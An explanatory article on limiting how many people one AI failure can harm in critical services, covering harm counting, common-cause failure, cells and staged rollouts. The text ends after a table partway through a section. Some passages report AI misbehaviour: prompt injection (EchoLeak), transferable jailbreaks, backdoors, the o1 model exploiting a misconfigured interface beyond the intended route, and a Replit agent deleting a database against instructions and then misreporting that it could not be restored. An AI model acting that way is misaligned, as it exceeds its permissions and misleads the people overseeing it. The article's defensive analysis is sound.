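# Limiting how many people one AI failure can affect in critical services

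## What blast radius means and how to count the people affected

The blast radius of a failure is the number of people or systems that one fault can harm before someone stops it. Software engineers took the phrase from explosives and use it mostly for outages and bad updates. *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025), a talk for customers of the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines it as the maximum impact that a system failure or faulty change might cause. Slides that USENIX, an association of computing professionals, published from a 2024 conference treat it as one measure of a system's reliability. Engineers work it out for each service by considering the ways it can fail and asking what the worst result would be.

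A critical service is one whose loss or error endangers life, health, income or public order, such as power, water, hospitals, payments or benefits. When such a service relies on an AI model, the same model may sort every patient or answer every caller. Every running copy has the same flaws, so one fault can affect everyone the service deals with.

Engineers disagree about how to limit that reach. Some would divide users into separate groups and release each change to a few groups first. Others would spread the work over different models, so that no single flaw affects everyone. A third camp would restrict what the model may do and keep people or older automation ready to take over. An operator can do all three at once, so the dispute is over which to rely on most.

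### Reach, probability, severity and reversibility

Blast radius is only one part of risk. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, separates four variables: the seriousness of the harm ("scale"), the number of people affected ("scope") and for how long, how far those people can return to their earlier situation, and how likely the harm is. It also includes the number of people in "severity". When counting the people affected, it is clearer to use "severity" only for how badly each person is harmed and to report the number of people separately.

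The number of people affected does not determine how severe or reversible the harm is. A model that suggests a fatal drug dose for one patient has a blast radius of one, but the harm cannot be undone. A fault that declines card payments for an hour may affect millions of people, most of whom can pay later. The Council of Europe's approach can account for both serious harm to a few people and slight harm to many, but it does not prescribe a formula for weighing one against the other.

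Blast radius is also separate from the probability of a fault. Suppose one service has a fault every ten years that harms 5,000 people, and another has a fault every year that harms 500. Both harm an average of 500 people a year, but they call for different work. Better testing makes faults rarer but doesn't limit how many people the remaining faults reach. Measures to limit blast radius assume that some fault will get through. Begg and Kang open with "Everything fails, all the time," a version of this assumption made famous by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer.

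### Unavailable, wrong or harmful

An AI model can let a service down in three ways, and each reaches people by its own route.

The model may be unavailable because its supplier has an outage, a network link breaks or the operator has switched it off. People then get a late answer or none at all, rather than a bad one. The harm depends on what they lose by waiting and whether anything else can do the model's job.

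The model may give wrong outputs while the service appears to run normally. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other US and foreign agencies, covers this case for industrial plants. A language model can produce a plausible but false response, and an operator who relies on it may run equipment in an unsafe condition, damage it or halt production. Simpler predictive models also make mistakes, such as raising false alarms that distract staff and cause needless shutdowns. In all these cases, a person acts on the output and may or may not catch the mistake before it causes harm.

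The model may also take harmful actions if it is an AI agent, meaning it is connected to software tools and has permission to use them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes agents, which can plan and act without a person intervening, from generative AI that makes content for people to use. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they need reboots. The same agencies report that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. CISA and its partners urge caution wherever AI directly influences the control of plant equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

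Which of these events occurs often depends less on the flaw than on how the model is connected to the rest of the system. For example, a model might underestimate the pressure in a water main. This flaw produces a wrong output if the model only gives an engineer a recommendation, but a harmful action if the model can change the pump settings itself. If the engineer notices and disconnects the model, it becomes unavailable and the plant has to run without it.

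### Where AI sits in these services

Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment "operational technology". CISA and its partners show where AI fits among these systems using the Purdue Model, a long-established scheme that arranges a plant's systems in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the company's office networks at the top.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
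|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training predictive models or spotting unusual readings |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
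| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including its archive of plant data | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Language models and agents that streamline business processes; analysis of plant and office data for threats and faults |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to equipment such as valves and breakers. Language models, the kind of AI the public knows best, typically work farther from the equipment, at levels 4 and 5, often on data that the company has exported from the plant.

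That arrangement affects how far a fault spreads. A controller at level 1 governs one process, so a fault in that controller alone stays local, though its effects are physical. An error in a business system at level 4 harms nobody directly, but it can affect maintenance schedules or priorities at many sites. This rule of thumb fails if a supplier installs the same model in every controller it sells.

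The agencies' map also mixes established uses with potential ones and does not show how many plants have adopted them. The way plants use AI may already be changing. CISA and its partners note that equipment vendors are building AI into their devices, and the agencies expect more devices that can modify control. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, lists systems that infrastructure operators may use, including autonomous robots and vehicles and agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own. NIST plans to turn the note into risk-management guidance for those operators.

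Public services have no such layers between the model and the people it serves. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, put an AI phone bot on its national helpline in April 2025, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. In September 2025, automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls to that number. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, describes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. The audit reports almost 2.9 million automated calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from roughly 300,000 the year before. Those totals cover every kind of automation on the line, so the chatbot's own share is smaller. The growth figure is also rough, because the auditors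 did not check the earlier year's data and the agency for a time counted automated responses instead of calls.

A wrong answer from a benefits agency's phone line can cost a caller income. AARP made about 25 test calls to one such line, which was answered by a bot. On some calls the bot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others it failed to distinguish retirement benefits from Supplemental Security Income, a safety-net payment with different rules. AARP calls the test unscientific, and 25 calls are far too few to estimate an error rate.

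### The counting formula

A simple product gives the number of people that one fault harms:

N = V × s × p × T

- V is the number of contacts the service handles in a day, such as calls, claims or patients.
- s is the share of those contacts that the faulty version serves, from 0 to 1.
- p is the fraction of the contacts it serves that end in harm.
- T is the number of days from the first harm until someone stops the fault.

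An invented example shows how it works. A national health triage service handles 1,000,000 contacts a day, and an AI model decides how urgently each person needs care. A new version has a fault that wrongly downgrades 1 contact in 1,000, so that someone who should see a doctor today hears that next week will do. The faulty version serves everyone, and five days pass before staff withdraw it. Then V is 1,000,000, s is 1, p is 0.001 and T is 5, and

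N = 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 5 = 5,000 people harmed.

Over those five days, five million contacts were exposed to the fault. That larger figure is the exposure, V × s × T, which cloud engineers usually have in mind. In AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), for instance, a failure in an undivided application affects 100% of customers, whereas a failure in one of ten equal, separate copies leaves 90% of requests unaffected. Both examples describe s and omit p, which is reasonable for an outage because every request to the broken copy fails. When the fault produces wrong outputs instead, most people who encounter the faulty version are not harmed. In the triage case, exposure alone would overstate the harm a thousandfold.

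Operators of real services rarely know all four terms. For the Social Security helpline in September 2025, V was about 170,000 calls a day and s was at most 0.31, so a fault shared by all the automation could have affected up to 53,000 calls a day. No one has published p, the fraction of those calls that would end in a harmful mistake. The agency surveys callers after they speak to an employee, but the inspector general found that callers who receive only automated service do not get that survey. The agency also reviews transcripts and collects comments through its website, which might reveal a bad answer but do not measure the rate of harm. If 1 automated call in 100 ended in a harmful mistake, N would grow by about 530 a day; at 1 in 10,000, by about five.

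The formula has other limitations. It counts contacts, so it overstates the number of people affected if the same person calls three times and gets the same bad advice each time. It also treats s and p as constant, but a release may spread over a week, in which case each day should be calculated separately and the results added. Finally, it gives an average, which can hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose the triage fault affects only people who describe their symptoms in a second language, and they make up 2% of contacts, or 20,000 a day. All 1,000 daily errors then fall on this group, so its error rate is 1 in 20, although the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. The Council of Europe uses the term "level of exposure" for the proportion of a group that a system harms, and gives the example of poorer people and a model that allocates public benefits.

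The meaning of p also depends on the kind of event. When the model is unavailable, p is the fraction of people the delay harms, which may be small for a pension query and large for chest pain. For wrong outputs, p is the fraction of people who receive a harmful answer that they or staff then act on. The triage example counts every wrongful downgrade as a harm, although some of the people downgraded would recover anyway. The formula fits harmful actions least well, because a single action can affect a whole town. For these, V has to count the model's actions, and the result must be multiplied by the number of people each harmful action affects.

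Some of the people harmed will never have used the service. CISA and its partners define safety in operational technology in terms of systems that can injure people or damage property, and their examples include operating a dam and controlling road traffic. Someone who lives downstream of a dam has no contact with its software, so they are not counted in V. The triage service can also harm people who never used it. If the fault ran the other way and marked minor complaints as urgent, emergency departments would fill up, and walk-in patients who had never contacted the service would wait longer. A complete count adds these people to N as a separate estimate. This estimate will usually be less certain than the one for callers, because an operator has records of its callers but not of the other people affected.

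The three views differ in which terms their measures reduce. Dividing users and staging releases mainly reduce s, because the faulty version serves fewer people, and also reduce T if a check on the first group stops the release early. Using several models also reduces s if the models do not share the fault, and can lower p where one model checks another. Limiting what the model may do is meant to lower p by keeping a bad output from causing harm, while a working fallback shortens T because staff can switch the model off without closing the service. None of these measures does much to change V, the number of people who need help that day.

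## How a model's failures differ from a component's

Engineers developed most of their methods for containing faults by working with physical parts such as pumps and relays. When the bearings in a waterworks pump wear out and seize, the flow drops, and a gauge or a puddle alerts staff. They start the spare, which usually works because it has worn independently of the first pump. An AI model's failures come from flaws it had when it went into service or from later changes, rather than from wear, and a second copy has the same flaws.

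*Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines a failure as the point at which an item can no longer perform a required function. The requirement often includes a number. If a shutdown valve must close within 15 seconds and takes 16, it has failed. If a pump must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute, it can fail in four ways: no flow, too little, too much, or a flow that fluctuates too widely. A designer can plan for all four, but nobody can write such a short list for a model that answers benefit questions in free text.

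Components do not always fail visibly, though. A shutdown valve may stand open for months, and if it jams in that position, nobody knows until a test or an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand class this as a "dangerous undetected" failure. Plants test for it on a schedule, which is practical because they only need to check whether the valve closes in time.

### Random, systematic and common-cause failure

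IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built from electrical and programmable parts, sorts failures by cause. A random failure comes from wear or chance and affects one unit at a time. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but the rate at which relays stick may be predictable, according to *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, the drilling industry's glossary. A predictable rate lets engineers calculate probabilities.

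A systematic failure comes from a flaw in design, code, data or training that every copy shares. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, someone first makes a mistake, such as a programming error or an inadequate specification, and the mistake then stays in the system as a latent fault, which does no harm until particular conditions arise. The failure recurs whenever those conditions do, until someone corrects the flaw.

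Those conditions can arise at random, so a systematic failure may look like a random one in the records. The triage model in the earlier example, which wrongly downgrades 1 contact in 1,000, would leave a log much like that of a relay that sticks once in 1,000 operations. Retrying a stuck relay may well work, but the model is likely to repeat its wrong answer if the same patient describes the same symptoms again.

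A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate units from one shared cause. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, gives the example of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to material around the cables, and the fire disabled wiring for several safety systems, including some meant to back each other up. Zio distinguishes this from a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part puts more load on the others, as in the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America.

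Both common-cause and cascading failures can happen in a public service. If a benefits agency uses one model to answer calls and draft letters, a flaw in the model can disrupt both at once, which is a common-cause failure. If the phone bot goes down and its callers overwhelm the human staff, that is a cascading failure. Copies of the same software are especially prone to common-cause failure because, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out, a systematic fault present in several units will make them all fail under similar conditions.

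### Planning for one failure at a time

Nuclear plants and power grids both follow rules about the loss of a single item. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, requires in its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* that a safety system still do its job after any one component fails. Engineers call this the single-failure criterion. It counts everything that follows from one event as a single failure, so if a burst pipe floods two pumps, the plant must be able to cope without either.

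The counterpart in power grids is the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of elements in the network. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*, which covers high-voltage transmission, requires the elements that remain after a fault to handle the new situation without breaching the grid's security limits. Operators check this by simulating each fault on a "contingency list".

Shared design flaws fit awkwardly into both schemes. The European regulation has a separate term, "exceptional contingency", for several simultaneous faults with a common cause. The NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary*, a table of rules for common-cause failures, also distinguishes a single malfunction from a defect in a digital design. A single malfunction is within the plant's design basis, the set of events the plant must be built to withstand, and engineers analyse it using conservative assumptions. They may use best-estimate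 assumptions for a design defect, which is outside that basis.

That leniency is easier to defend for a short, carefully reviewed program than for an AI model, whose routine errors come from this kind of shared flaw. Suppose a hospital group runs two copies of one triage model on servers in different cities. This meets the N-1 criterion if a server catches fire, but it doesn't protect against the model's mistakes.

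### The beta-factor calculation

The beta-factor model shows how much a shared cause reduces the value of a spare. It divides each unit's failures into two parts: a fraction β that strikes all the redundant units together, and a remainder that strikes each unit separately. If each unit fails with probability q when someone needs it, the probability that both units in a pair fail is

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

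The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

If two pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 demands, q is 0.001. If their failures are independent, β is 0 and both pumps fail once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, β is 0.1 and P is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000, which makes a double failure about 100 times more likely. If β is 1, both fail once in 1,000 demands and the spare adds no protection.

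| β | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The right-hand column shows why adding copies gives little protection against a shared flaw. At a β of 0.1, three pumps are barely more reliable than two. But the model assumes that a shared cause always strikes every unit, so it can understate the benefit of a third or fourth.

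Engineers can estimate β with a checklist in IEC 61508 that covers factors such as how well the units are separated. For sensors and valves, the estimate usually falls between 1% and 10%. These estimates rest on generic assumptions, and engineers have few operating records from which to estimate β for software.

Two copies of one AI model have a β close to 1 when they receive the same input. The faulty triage model harmed 5,000 people, or 1 in every 1,000 contacts. Suppose a second model with the same error rate had checked every decision, so that a patient was harmed only if both models were wrong. If their errors were independent, about five people would have been harmed. At a β of 0.1, the number would have been about 500, and at a β of 1, still 5,000. If the second model were a different one, the number would probably fall between five and 5,000, depending on how often the two made the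 same mistakes.

β is also a property of how the service uses the copies. If one copy reads only the caller's words and another reads only the medical record, they may well err on different patients. Their β will then be lower, although their weights are identical.

### Shared weights and random sampling

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model produces. A supplier loads the same weights onto every server, so all instances, or running copies, are identical. In June 2024 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled all 672 of its cars after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix. All the cars ran the same software, so Waymo could correct the whole fleet with one update, without diagnosing each car separately. Operators can usually correct a shared flaw this way once they know about it.

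Organisations can share more than a model's weights. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes training data, document collections, cloud providers and update channels in the AI supply chain. A compromise anywhere in that chain can affect otherwise unconnected organisations. For example, two utilities with different models might both draw on the same faulty equipment manual.

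Randomness can make copies of a language model look independent. CISA and its partners explain that developers usually build it in, so a model does not always give the same response to the same input. Two copies may therefore disagree about one patient, but both draw their answers from the same probabilities, which their shared weights determine. If those weights make a wrong answer likely for one patient, it is likely in every copy.

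A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let e be the chance that the model errs on a particular contact, and suppose that e averages 1 in 1,000 across all contacts. Two random samples on the same contact are both wrong with probability e², so the overall rate of double errors is the average of e²:

average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e

The first term on the right is the rate for independent errors, and the variance measures how much difficulty varies between contacts. If every contact is equally difficult, the variance is zero and both samples are wrong once in a million contacts. Suppose instead that 1 contact in 500 is hard, and that the model gets those wrong half the time and never errs on the rest. The average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but both samples are wrong on 1 contact in 2,000, which is equivalent to a β of about 0.5.

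Sampling twice still has some use in the uneven case, where the two answers disagree on 1 contact in 1,000 and a nurse could review those patients. If the model always errs on its hard contacts, however, the two answers agree every time and nobody receives a warning.

### Wrong answers that look normal

A seized pump stops the water, but a language model that makes an error usually still produces text of the expected kind. These models generate words that are likely to follow the words before them, and a false statement can be as likely in that sense as a true one. The text rarely shows any sign of the error that an operator or an alarm could detect.

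*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In one recording, a speaker described a boy and an umbrella, and the transcript added that the boy had killed a number of people. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a note-taking tool built on Whisper, and that the tool erased the original audio, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could not check it against the recording. Nabla, the tool's maker, had tuned its version of Whisper on medical language, so the tool's error rate may have differed from 1%.

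Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure that would be harder to notice than a bizarre sentence about killing. An attacker tampers with the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant uses. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but consistent with normal procedure, and an operator who is short of time accepts it.

Many errors also affect only certain inputs or groups. A model can be unreliable where it had few training examples or where its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted each patient's future costs as a substitute for medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients,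 so the model gave Black patients lower scores. A simulated correction raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That model predicted costs well, so checking its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem. An engineer who tests a few pumps from a batch learns something about the rest because they all do the same job, but a model's good results on most patients give no such assurance about the others.

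Situations that nobody anticipated are harder still, because there may be no examples to test with. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a position paper on AI in infrastructure, argues that systems in novel conditions may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. The paper presents this as a general weakness and does not measure how often it occurs. If this is right, models are least dependable in an emergency, when mistakes do the most harm.

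### Faults that appear after installation

A model can become less accurate without any change to its weights. CISA and its partners call this model drift and attribute it to new data that the original training data did not represent. For example, a factory may change its production process so that a predictive model no longer classifies normal readings correctly.

Hospitals saw this early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many in the United States used a model from the records company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because the change in patients had led to false alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*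 (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because the patients who remained were sicker on average.

Pumps deteriorate too, but each at its own rate. A change in the world can affect every exposed copy of a model in the same week. The hospitals in the count belonged to four separate health systems, and none had made a mistake that the others could have avoided by staying separate.

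Suppliers also change their models. An operator that uses a model over the internet may not choose when a new version arrives. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same programming tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version placed around its code, so the code had not necessarily become worse. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program that passed the output straight to another computer would have stopped working.

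Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version while they test the next one. This only postpones the change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. A waterworks can keep an old pump in service for as long as it can find parts. Operators can do the same with a model only if they have a copy of the weights and can run it themselves.

### Crafted inputs and actions outside the task

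Components wear out at random, but an attacker can deliberately look for a model's flaws. CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two.

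In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email and send internal data to the attacker, without anyone clicking a link. The same email could in principle have worked against many other companies that used Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

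An attacker can practise on a different model first. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found strings of characters that made small public models answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial models from other developers. An attacker may also tamper with the training data to plant a hidden "backdoor". Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a model with a backdoor can appear to work normally until a trigger activates it. Every copy of the model would have the same backdoor.

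AI agents can also take purposeful steps outside their task without any attacker. Training rewards an agent for reaching a goal, and steps that its designers never considered may help it do so. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a security test in which the model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret text. The target failed to start because of a bug, and the model took a route that the testers had not intended. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface for the test machines and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret.

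In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. It is debatable whether this was purposeful in the same sense as the o1 case, since nobody has shown what goal the deletion served.

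Spare units are little help against this kind of failure. They take over when a unit stops working, but an agent that acts outside its task is still running, possibly quite effectively. It can also interfere with safeguards, as the agent in the earlier example did when it disabled security updates. If several instances can exchange messages, one may draw others into the same action.

### What is new compared with ordinary software

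Most of these differences are clearer between models and pumps than between models and other software. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is a well-known case of redundant units failing together, and it involved no AI. The rocket's main and backup navigation units ran identical software from the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and one reading became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup shut down first, and the main unit followed within a fraction of a second for the same reason. The rocket then veered off course and broke up. β was effectively 1, and the change in flight path had exposed a latent fault.

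Ordinary software also produces wrong outputs that people believe. In the United Kingdom, the Post Office's Horizon accounting system reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. In cases that relied on its figures, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices.

| Feature of model failures | Counterpart in ordinary software | What models change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Identical code on every machine | Little, except that random sampling can hide the shared flaw |
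| Plausible wrong output | False figures from an accounting system | Errors can come with fluent explanations, on almost any subject |
| Failure for certain inputs or groups | Bugs in rarely used parts of a program | Nobody can find the affected inputs by reading the code |
| Drift | Old code in new conditions | Accuracy can decline gradually, without an error message |
| Supplier updates | Automatic updates and online services | One update can alter behaviour across many unrelated tasks |
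| Crafted inputs | Computer viruses and other exploits | Plain language can carry the attack |
| Action outside the task | No close counterpart | The system can assemble steps that no programmer wrote |

Most rows in the table describe a difference of degree. The difficulty of finding and repairing a flaw is closer to a difference in kind, although very large conventional programs can be nearly as hard to repair as a model. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a systematic failure should in theory never reappear once properly corrected. In the Ariane program, engineers could find the faulty conversion, change it and check the result. A model's behaviour is spread across its weights, so there is usually no single line to correct. Developers can retrain the model on examples of the mistake, but then have to test whether the change covers similar cases and whether it has made anything else worse.

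Purposeful action outside the task is the kind of failure most likely to be new. A conventional program can do great damage, but only by carrying out instructions that someone wrote. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them in advance the way a designer lists the four ways a pump can fail. Anyone who gives an agent access to a control system therefore has to consider every action its permissions allow, including those unrelated to its task.

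## The case for dividing users into groups and releasing changes in stages

Cloud systems are too large for anyone to list every way they can fail. Engineers therefore try to build each service so that no single change or surge of requests can affect every user at once.

The case is strongest for failures caused by changes, because the operator decides when changes happen. New software and new settings trigger most of Google's incidents, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's handbook for reliability engineers. *Deploy Safety*, from the workplace-messaging company Slack, attributes 73% of the incidents that affected customers to the company's own changes. Nobody knows in advance which update will be faulty, but an operator can give every update to a few people first. Overload, by contrast, comes without notice, so engineers have to divide the service beforehand.

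### Cells

A cell is a self-contained copy of a service that handles a fixed share of users. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) compares cells to the compartments of a ship, whose walls, or bulkheads, confine a leak to one part of the hull. Each cell has a maximum size, and the operator adds cells as demand grows.

To build a triage service this way, a hospital group would first choose a partition key, a piece of information included in every request, such as a patient number. A program called a router uses the key to always send each patient's requests to the same cell. That cell handles them entirely, without calling other cells or sharing a database with them.

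Cells are especially useful when a request crashes any server that handles it. For a language model, such a request might contain a document so long that it exhausts the server's memory. In an undivided service, the request can move to another server after each crash until none are left. With 20 equal cells, it can take down only one, and the other 95% of users are unaffected.

But every cell depends on the router. AWS calls it a single point of failure and advises engineers to keep it as simple as possible. The router should also hold its own copy of the list that matches users to cells, so it can keep working if the software that manages the cells fails.

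AWS recommends choosing a key that follows the natural divisions of the work, which for a hospital group might mean one cell per hospital. Staff would then know which cell they depend on. Dividing patients at random would make the cells more alike and easier to compare, but a failure in one cell would affect some patients in every ward.

AWS asks designers whether it is better for all customers to have 5% of their requests fail, or for 5% of customers to have every request fail. The total number of failures is about the same if customers make similar numbers of requests. A hospital group can often manage the second case more easily, because it can send extra nurses to the one affected site. But patients at that site gain nothing by trying again, so they need another way to get help.

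### Bulkheads and circuit breakers

Engineers also use the word "bulkhead" for a division between pools of resources inside a service. Suppose a hospital's AI servers triage patients and draft discharge letters, and can process 100 requests at a time. If the records office requests 10,000 letters at once, the letters can fill every slot and leave patients waiting. If the hospital reserves 80 slots for triage and 20 for letters, the letters queue while triage continues. However, triage cannot use idle letter slots on a busy night unless the hospital allows it, which weakens the division.

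A circuit breaker stops a service from repeatedly calling another one that is failing. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised the idea in his 2007 book *Release It!*. The breaker is a small program that sits between the two services and works in three states:

1. While it is closed, it passes requests through and counts how many fail or take too long.
2. If failures exceed a limit, such as half of the last 20 requests, it opens. It then rejects new requests at once, and the calling service can send patients to a nurse instead.
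3. After a pause of perhaps 30 seconds, it lets a trial request through. If that succeeds, the breaker closes again. Otherwise it stays open for another pause.

Without a circuit breaker, each request to a failed model occupies a slot until it times out. Callers then try again, which adds to the load and can stop the model from recovering. But an ordinary breaker only counts errors and delays, so it records a fluent wrong answer as a success if the model returns it promptly.

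### Shuffle sharding

In plain sharding, engineers divide servers into fixed groups, or shards, and assign each customer to one shard. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* starts with an example of eight servers in four pairs. If one customer's traffic breaks its pair, all the customers on that pair, 25% of the total, lose service.

Shuffle sharding uses the same eight servers but lets the pairs overlap. One customer might have servers 1 and 4, another 1 and 8. The number of possible pairs is

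8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28.

If customers are spread evenly over these pairs, 1 in 28 (about 3.6%) shares both servers with the customer whose traffic breaks them. That is a seventh of the proportion under fixed pairs.

| Servers shared with the customer that causes the failure | Number of pairs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | Service stops |
| One | 12 | Service continues if the customer's software retries on the other server |
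| Neither | 15 | No direct effect |

The 12 pairs in the middle row depend on retries, which move their traffic to the six surviving servers. If every pair carries equal traffic, each of those six servers does about 29% more work, so the method still needs spare capacity.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of servers. Amazon's Route 53 service, which helps browsers find websites, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That allows about 730 billion combinations, and AWS ensures that no two domains share more than two servers. When attackers flood one domain with traffic, AWS can move it to dedicated capacity while the other domains keep working.

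An AI supplier could use the same method for the hospitals and agencies it serves. If one agency's software got stuck in a loop and sent millions of requests, it would overwhelm only the servers assigned to that agency. The method works best when servers don't have to store data, because storage makes overlapping groups harder to manage. AWS suggests using shuffle sharding within a cell but not across cells, which should stay separate.

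### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to a growing share of users and checks the results before each increase. The first group is called the canary. Google's engineers compare the canary with a control group that still has the old version. They prefer this to comparing the whole service before and after a release, because people may use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

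The two groups need separate measurements. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and serves 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which might look like normal variation. Google's engineers can see the fault clearly when they chart each version separately.

AWS (2021), in comments to NIST, describes how a typical Amazon team releases software across its Regions, which are clusters of data centres in different parts of the world:

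1. The new version goes to one machine, which typically handles at most 10% of requests in its area. The team's software watches it for at least an hour.
2. The version spreads through a Region with little traffic, one section at a time, and then waits at least 12 hours.
3. It moves to a busy Region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.
4. It goes to larger groups of Regions, with a wait of at least two to four hours after each group.

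The whole process takes four or five business days by default, and longer for large or highly critical services. Amazon calls the waiting periods "bake time". Each period also requires a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a particular type, because light use gives little evidence that a change is safe.

Rollback means restoring the previous version. Amazon's deployment software does this automatically when errors, delays or other warning signs cross a set limit, often before an engineer starts investigating. The old version must be able to read any data the new one has written, so the team runs both side by side before the release. A feature flag, a setting that turns one function on or off, is a quicker option. AWS notes that an operator can switch off a faulty feature without rolling back the rest of the software.

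A blue/green deployment keeps two full copies of the service and moves users from one to the other. This makes rollback almost immediate but needs twice the resources. If everyone moves at once, the quick rollback shortens a failure but does not reduce the share of people affected.

Slack's experience suggests that fast rollback is worth the effort. The company wanted to detect a bad release before it reached 10% of its machines and to correct it automatically within 10 minutes. From the February–April 2024 quarter to January 2025, the hours of customer disruption caused by its changes fell by 90%. The largest improvement came after Slack introduced automatic rollback. However, Slack measured from its worst quarter and made many other changes in the same period, so rollback alone probably reduced disruption by less than 90%.

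Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Waze was judging its own methods, and the other three-quarters of incidents would still need other defences. The estimate also comes from conventional software, where many faults produce an error or a delay that a computer can count.

### How many people each stage protects

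In the earlier triage example, a faulty model handles 1,000,000 contacts a day and wrongly downgrades 1 in 1,000. If staff always take five days to stop it, the harm depends only on the share of contacts the new version handles.

| Release | Share of contacts | Contacts exposed in five days | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 100% | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| One of 20 equal cells | 5% | 250,000 | 250 |
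| Canary | 1% | 50,000 | 50 |

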